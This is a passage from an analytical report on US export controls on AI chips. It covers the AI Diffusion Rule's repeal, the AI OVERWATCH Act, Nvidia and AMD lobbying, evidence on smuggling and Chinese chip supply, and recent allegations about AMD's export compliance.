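According to Mills' account of a Politico report from 29 September 2026, Nvidia and AMD had both stepped up their lobbying of the White House and senior Commerce Department officials. Both companies reportedly wanted the administration to persuade lawmakers to remove or soften limits on chip sales to China in the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. A week before the report, Huang and Su had both attended a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

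There is less evidence of AMD's role in the campaign than of Nvidia's. Mills says both companies argued that broad restrictions would speed up China's own chipmaking, but quotes only Huang by name. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the campaign's most prominent critic, directed her complaints at Nvidia. AMD may have been an equal partner, or it may have supported an effort that Nvidia led.

One of their targets was the AI OVERWATCH Act. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, after Trump decided to allow H200 sales. The bill would require the administration to notify Congress of AI chip sales to adversary countries. The original draft covered chips at least as capable as Nvidia's H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). That would include AMD's MI325X and probably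 the MI308.

The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees would have 30 days to review a licence and could block it, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). The review is modelled on the process Congress has used for foreign arms sales since 1976. Mast also promised that the act would greatly increase exports to allies, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. AMD had little reason to oppose that part, which is close to what Su asked for in 2025, and the reported lobbying concerned China.

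Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, after adding a two-year ban on selling chips from Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell family to China, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill.

Su's request for stability could support either side of this debate. A statute is harder to change than the policies of 2025 and 2026, under which the government blocked AMD's sales to China, then allowed them for 15% of the revenue, and then offered to license a stronger chip on new terms. But a 30-day review would add another point at which AMD could lose a sale after months of preparation. A fixed technical limit written into law would have met her request better than a congressional veto, but it might also have shut AMD out of the Chinese market for good.

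In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the act into the Senate's version of the defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the wider bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the act still appears to be only a proposal. To become law as part of the defence bill, it has to stay in the single text the two chambers negotiate, and the president, whose own chip sales the act would let Congress block, then has to sign that text.

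## The case for the rule and the evidence since it ended

### The case for worldwide limits

Su and Huang both expected buyers who could not get American chips to turn to Chinese ones. Supporters of worldwide limits doubted that China had enough chips to offer. They also feared that China would still end up using chips sold freely to the rest of the world.

Smuggling is the most obvious way for that to happen, and BIS had cited the risk of diversion as its reason for licensing exports everywhere. In June 2026, David Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told a Senate committee that the research group Epoch AI estimated smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate was about 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI computing power. These figures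 are very uncertain, but even the lowest is nearly six times the 50,000 H100s that a tier-two country could have installed under its basic cap.

Feith also pointed to the March 2026 indictment of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. In November, Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) described a similar failure at a Chinese research centre on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled technology. These cases involve Nvidia's chips, but that is only weak evidence that AMD guards its own better, since smugglers naturally concentrate on the market leader.

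The AI Diffusion Rule would have let BIS examine large orders for a country like Malaysia before the chips left, and its caps would have limited how many could be smuggled onward. A determined smuggler could still have evaded it. Each buyer could have ordered about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, so thirty shell companies could have obtained as many chips in one year as a whole country's cap, if exporters did not recognise them as shells.

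A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on them over the internet. Feith said that Chinese firms rent chips in South-East Asia, the Middle East and even Virginia. He said the Biden administration had issued a restriction on this in its last days, but the Trump administration unwound it and had not yet replaced it. The caps would have helped crudely, by limiting how many chips a data centre could buy and then rent out.

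The argument for keeping the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries starts with scale. Feith told senators that training larger models and running more experiments depend on access to vast numbers of advanced chips. If so, the location of the biggest clusters matters, because a government can inspect or shut down a data centre on its own soil but has much less power over one abroad. In its summary of the rule, BIS presented the new exceptions and the approval scheme for data centres as ways to ease exports to places that raised no security concerns. Poland was capped despite being a NATO member, and could reasonably have questioned what security concern it raised.

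Some people who make these arguments did not want the caps. Feith said the Trump administration had "some good reasons" to stop enforcing the rule. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to BIS that the rule had put exports of American AI technology to allies at risk. Both men mainly wanted tighter controls on Chinese buyers, wherever they operate. Su could have accepted most of that and still objected to the rule.

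### Whether buyers turn to Chinese chips

BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so nobody can directly observe its effect on buyers. The best evidence is about how many chips China could have supplied and what buyers did after the repeal.

So far, the supply figures support the rule's defenders. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year and would deliver most of them within China (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Even if Huawei had exported all of them, they would only have matched the number of H100s that four tier-two countries could have installed under their caps. Kessler also warned against "a false sense of security", because China was "catching up quickly".

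Feith cited an estimate for 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Measuring output in equivalents of the B300, a recent Nvidia accelerator, the institute put US production at about 6.89 million and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the US total. One B300 is equivalent to several of Huawei's chips, so Huawei makes many more chips than that, and the number has presumably grown since 2025. But Chinese companies want those chips themselves. Feith said leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all publicly described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint.

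AMD's head of investor relations, Matthew Ramsay, made a similar point at a Citi conference in September 2025, saying that China had "a larger demand for AI processing silicon" than it could manufacture, according to Wccftech's *AMD Rejects ‘AI Bubble,’ Defends $500 Billion AI Market*. This counts against Su's warning to the Senate, because a country that cannot meet its own demand has few chips to offer Poland or India. AMD was still cautious about the Chinese market. Its finance chief, Jean Hu, said at the same conference that AMD was not starting new wafers for the MI308 and would sell its existing stock first, according to Fudzilla's *AMD freezes China GPU wafers despite fresh licences* (2025).

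China can also make less by itself than Huawei's past output suggests. In his letter for the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar described how Sophgo, a Chinese design firm acting as a front for Huawei, ordered about $500 million of wafers from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. Those orders gave Huawei millions of the pieces of silicon that do the computing inside its Ascend chips.

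None of this settles Su's longer-term claim that rival chips would improve as more people used them. Feith answered similar arguments by saying that China had come to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable US export controls, so it would have pursued its own chips anyway. He added that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

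The comparison with solar panels shows that China does not need export controls to motivate it to build an industry, but controls may still speed up its chip development. If Chinese customers cannot buy from Nvidia or AMD, Chinese chipmakers have a protected market where they can learn. This argument is stronger against the controls on China than against the AI Diffusion Rule, under which tier-two buyers could still have bought American chips.

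Ahmed (2026) argues in *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions* that export controls are creating the conditions for a chip trade between Russia and China. But Russia is under embargo, so its choices are weak evidence of how India would respond to a limit of 50,000 H100s.

Clear cases of tier-two buyers switching are hard to find. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. Buyers were also not entirely free to choose, because when BIS announced the repeal, it warned that using Ascend chips could violate US export controls.

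Saudi Arabia, which would have been a tier-two country, offers better evidence for Su. On 13 May 2025, as the repeal was being announced, AMD and the Saudi state-backed AI company Humain announced plans to invest up to $10 billion in 500 megawatts of AI computing capacity over five years. That could power about 330,000 accelerators if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. Saudi Arabia's basic cap under the rule would have allowed about 38,000 MI300Xs. The comparison is rough, because some of the capacity was to be in the United States and newer chips draw more power. But under the rule, Humain would almost certainly have needed BIS's approval as a data-centre operator.

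In November 2025, AMD, Cisco and Humain announced a joint venture to build up to one gigawatt of capacity by 2030, starting with 100 megawatts in Saudi Arabia. Both announcements describe planned capacity, so they do not show how many accelerators AMD has delivered. Humain also made a deal with Nvidia in May 2025. Humain evidently wanted American chips when it could get them, which fits Su's view, but nobody knows whether it would have turned to Huawei under a cap or applied for approval.

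Feith also questioned whether chip sales are the right measure of success. He argued that selling more chips to China could help Chinese firms train better models, build stronger cloud services and export both. If a Chinese cloud company fills a data centre in Malaysia with AMD accelerators, it has adopted an American platform by Su's reasoning, but by Feith's it is using American hardware to compete with Microsoft and OpenAI. AMD profits from the sale either way, so its interests and those of the United States may differ.

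### Whether simpler rules followed

In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, the government promised "a more streamlined framework" to replace the rule (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). Su had asked for rules that were simple and easy to follow and enforce. For the next eighteen months, the government mostly gave exporters guidance rather than new rules.

When BIS announced the repeal in May 2025, it warned companies about Ascend chips, cautioned them against letting American chips be used to train Chinese AI models, and described smugglers' tactics. It did not explain which parts of the unenforced rule still applied.

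That omission mattered most for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to Feith, US controls had covered Chinese firms at home and abroad since 2022, but the Biden administration folded those restrictions into the AI Diffusion Rule. Once BIS stopped enforcing the rule, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers full of chips that its parent could not.

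BIS addressed this on 31 May 2026 with guidance that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that the guidance covers AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap. GAO's finding that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect suggests that legally there was none. But BIS had told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule, so exporters could have reached opposite conclusions depending on whether they read the regulations or the announcement.

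A similar dispute arose over the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 to prevent another case like Sophgo's. It makes foundries (contract chipmakers) presume that any chip made at 14/16 nanometres or finer is a restricted AI chip, unless certain exceptions apply. Senator Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to BIS in July 2026 that this rule did not itself require licences but relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. In her view, BIS had therefore inadvertently removed the requirement that made the foundry rule work.

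Moolenaar was less alarmed. He called the position ambiguous and wrote that, as far as the House Select Committee on China knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept to the rule. Kessler had testified that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would break US rules, but Warren complained that he had not confirmed BIS was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement. Her point matters because a ban on supplying front companies does little good unless foundries have to look for them. Sophgo, for example, had passed Huawei's chips off as its own.

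BIS did try one simple rule, the "Affiliates Rule". In September 2025, it automatically extended the Entity List to foreign companies at least half owned by a listed one. This was much stricter than the previous policy, because listed firms could no longer buy through unlisted subsidiaries. The government suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Feith said it did so after Beijing threatened retaliation.

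The formal rescission in November 2026 ended some of this confusion. The same regulation narrows the ways foundries can clear chips from designers that BIS has not approved, according to Morrison Foerster. It also requires licences in five more countries, which is easier to understand than caps on about 120.

The controls on remote access are much harder to follow. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that share work count together towards the limit on computing power for Chinese companies. The control also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after receiving the chips. Operators that already provide more than the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. AMD therefore has to consider who rents computing power from its customers, as well as who buys its chips.

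The way the government made the rule also doesn't suggest the stability that Su wanted. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which a Council on Foreign Relations fellow had never seen happen with a BIS rule, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The rule came out as Trump left to meet Xi Jinping, and after reports that the Commerce Department had ignored chip smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

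Later in November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List. It suspected Megaspeed of diverting AI accelerators to China. Bloomberg had reported US concerns about the company eleven months before the listing. Shilov (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, questions whether the listing covers weaker chips.

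AMD has a lot at stake in the new rules. It billed customers in Singapore, one of the five countries, $4.28 billion in fiscal 2025 (Phillips, 2026, *AMD Just Plunged Almost 8%, Lost $67 Billion and Kept Falling*). That is about 12% of its revenue, but the figure includes all its products, while the new licence requirement covers only the most advanced chips.

### AMD's own record on enforcement

The customer checks that Su described to senators in 2025 were already in place in September 2024, when AMD's chief compliance officer, Tiffany Scurry (2024), explained them to a Senate subcommittee concerned about American chips in Russian weapons. She said AMD had turned away a newly formed company with no web presence and had stopped selling to another that would not, or could not, document how it used AMD's chips. She also said AMD's auditors inspected distributors' premises and checked shipping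 papers by hand.

Scurry was franker than Su about the limits of such checks. The battlefield parts AMD managed to trace were typically many years old, some more than a decade. Many of the chips it saw were mismarked or counterfeit, which made them difficult or impossible to track. She said the government could see far more of the illegal networks than AMD could. AMD was also researching ways to design its products to resist diversion. The proposed Chip Security Act, which Feith supports, would require makers of advanced chips to build in such measures.

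In September 2026, a restricted AMD chip, the XCZU47DR, turned up in a Chinese crowdfunding project. The chip receives, processes and generates radio signals, and is used in radar, communications and test equipment. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, called for the government to investigate AMD for treason. He said the project had a quote of about $1,000 for the chip, while its official price was $36,000 and American companies buying in bulk paid $4,000 to $5,000, according to 快科技's *分析师向AMD开炮* (2026), a Chinese news report. AMD denied selling or shipping the chip directly to restricted places and blamed diversion, according to Shilov's *Leading semiconductor analyst says AMD should be investigated for 'treason'* (2026).

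The oddly low price does not show that AMD was the seller. Authorised distributors in the United States and Europe were quoting waits of 40 to 52 weeks, so AMD had no obvious reason to sell the chip cheaply in China. Surplus stock or counterfeits seem at least as likely. 快科技 notes that dozens or even hundreds of companies have bought chips from this product line, and that an exception in the export rules lets commercial firms in some countries receive them without a licence. Someone could have sent them on to China from one of those countries. The chip is not an AI accelerator and the AI Diffusion Rule's caps did not cover it, but the officials who wrote the rule were worried about this kind of third-country route.

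On 19 November 2026, Hunterbrook Media made a different allegation against AMD, concerning IEIT Systems, a Chinese server maker that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in March 2025. Hunterbrook's affiliated fund, Hunterbrook Capital, had a short position in AMD, so it would profit if the shares fell. Phillips reports that Hunterbrook found IEIT had published at least six newer versions of AMD firmware, the code that lets AMD's chips run inside a server, since its listing. The latest appeared on 19 October 2026.

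Hunterbrook also found almost identical firmware at three other server makers: Maginfra in China, Kaytus in Singapore and Aivres in California. The Economic Times (2026) reports that Kaytus's accounts list IEIT as its ultimate holding company, and that a lawsuit over the ownership of Aivres, a former IEIT subsidiary, ended in a settlement.

Hunterbrook did not establish how the firmware reached IEIT. AMD, a distributor or a partner could have supplied it, and there may have been a licence. Phillips reports that Hunterbrook said its records did not on their own prove a violation of export law, and that AMD said the claims misrepresented its business. AMD's shares fell 7.7% that day, but the whole market was falling and small investors were selling AMD to buy shares in Anthropic, which had just begun trading.

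The case may expose a weakness in AMD's controls, which Su and Scurry described mainly as checks on orders and customers. A partner can forward a firmware file without ordering anything from AMD. If IEIT got the firmware through Kaytus, the Affiliates Rule might have applied, but the government had suspended that rule by the time the October update appeared.
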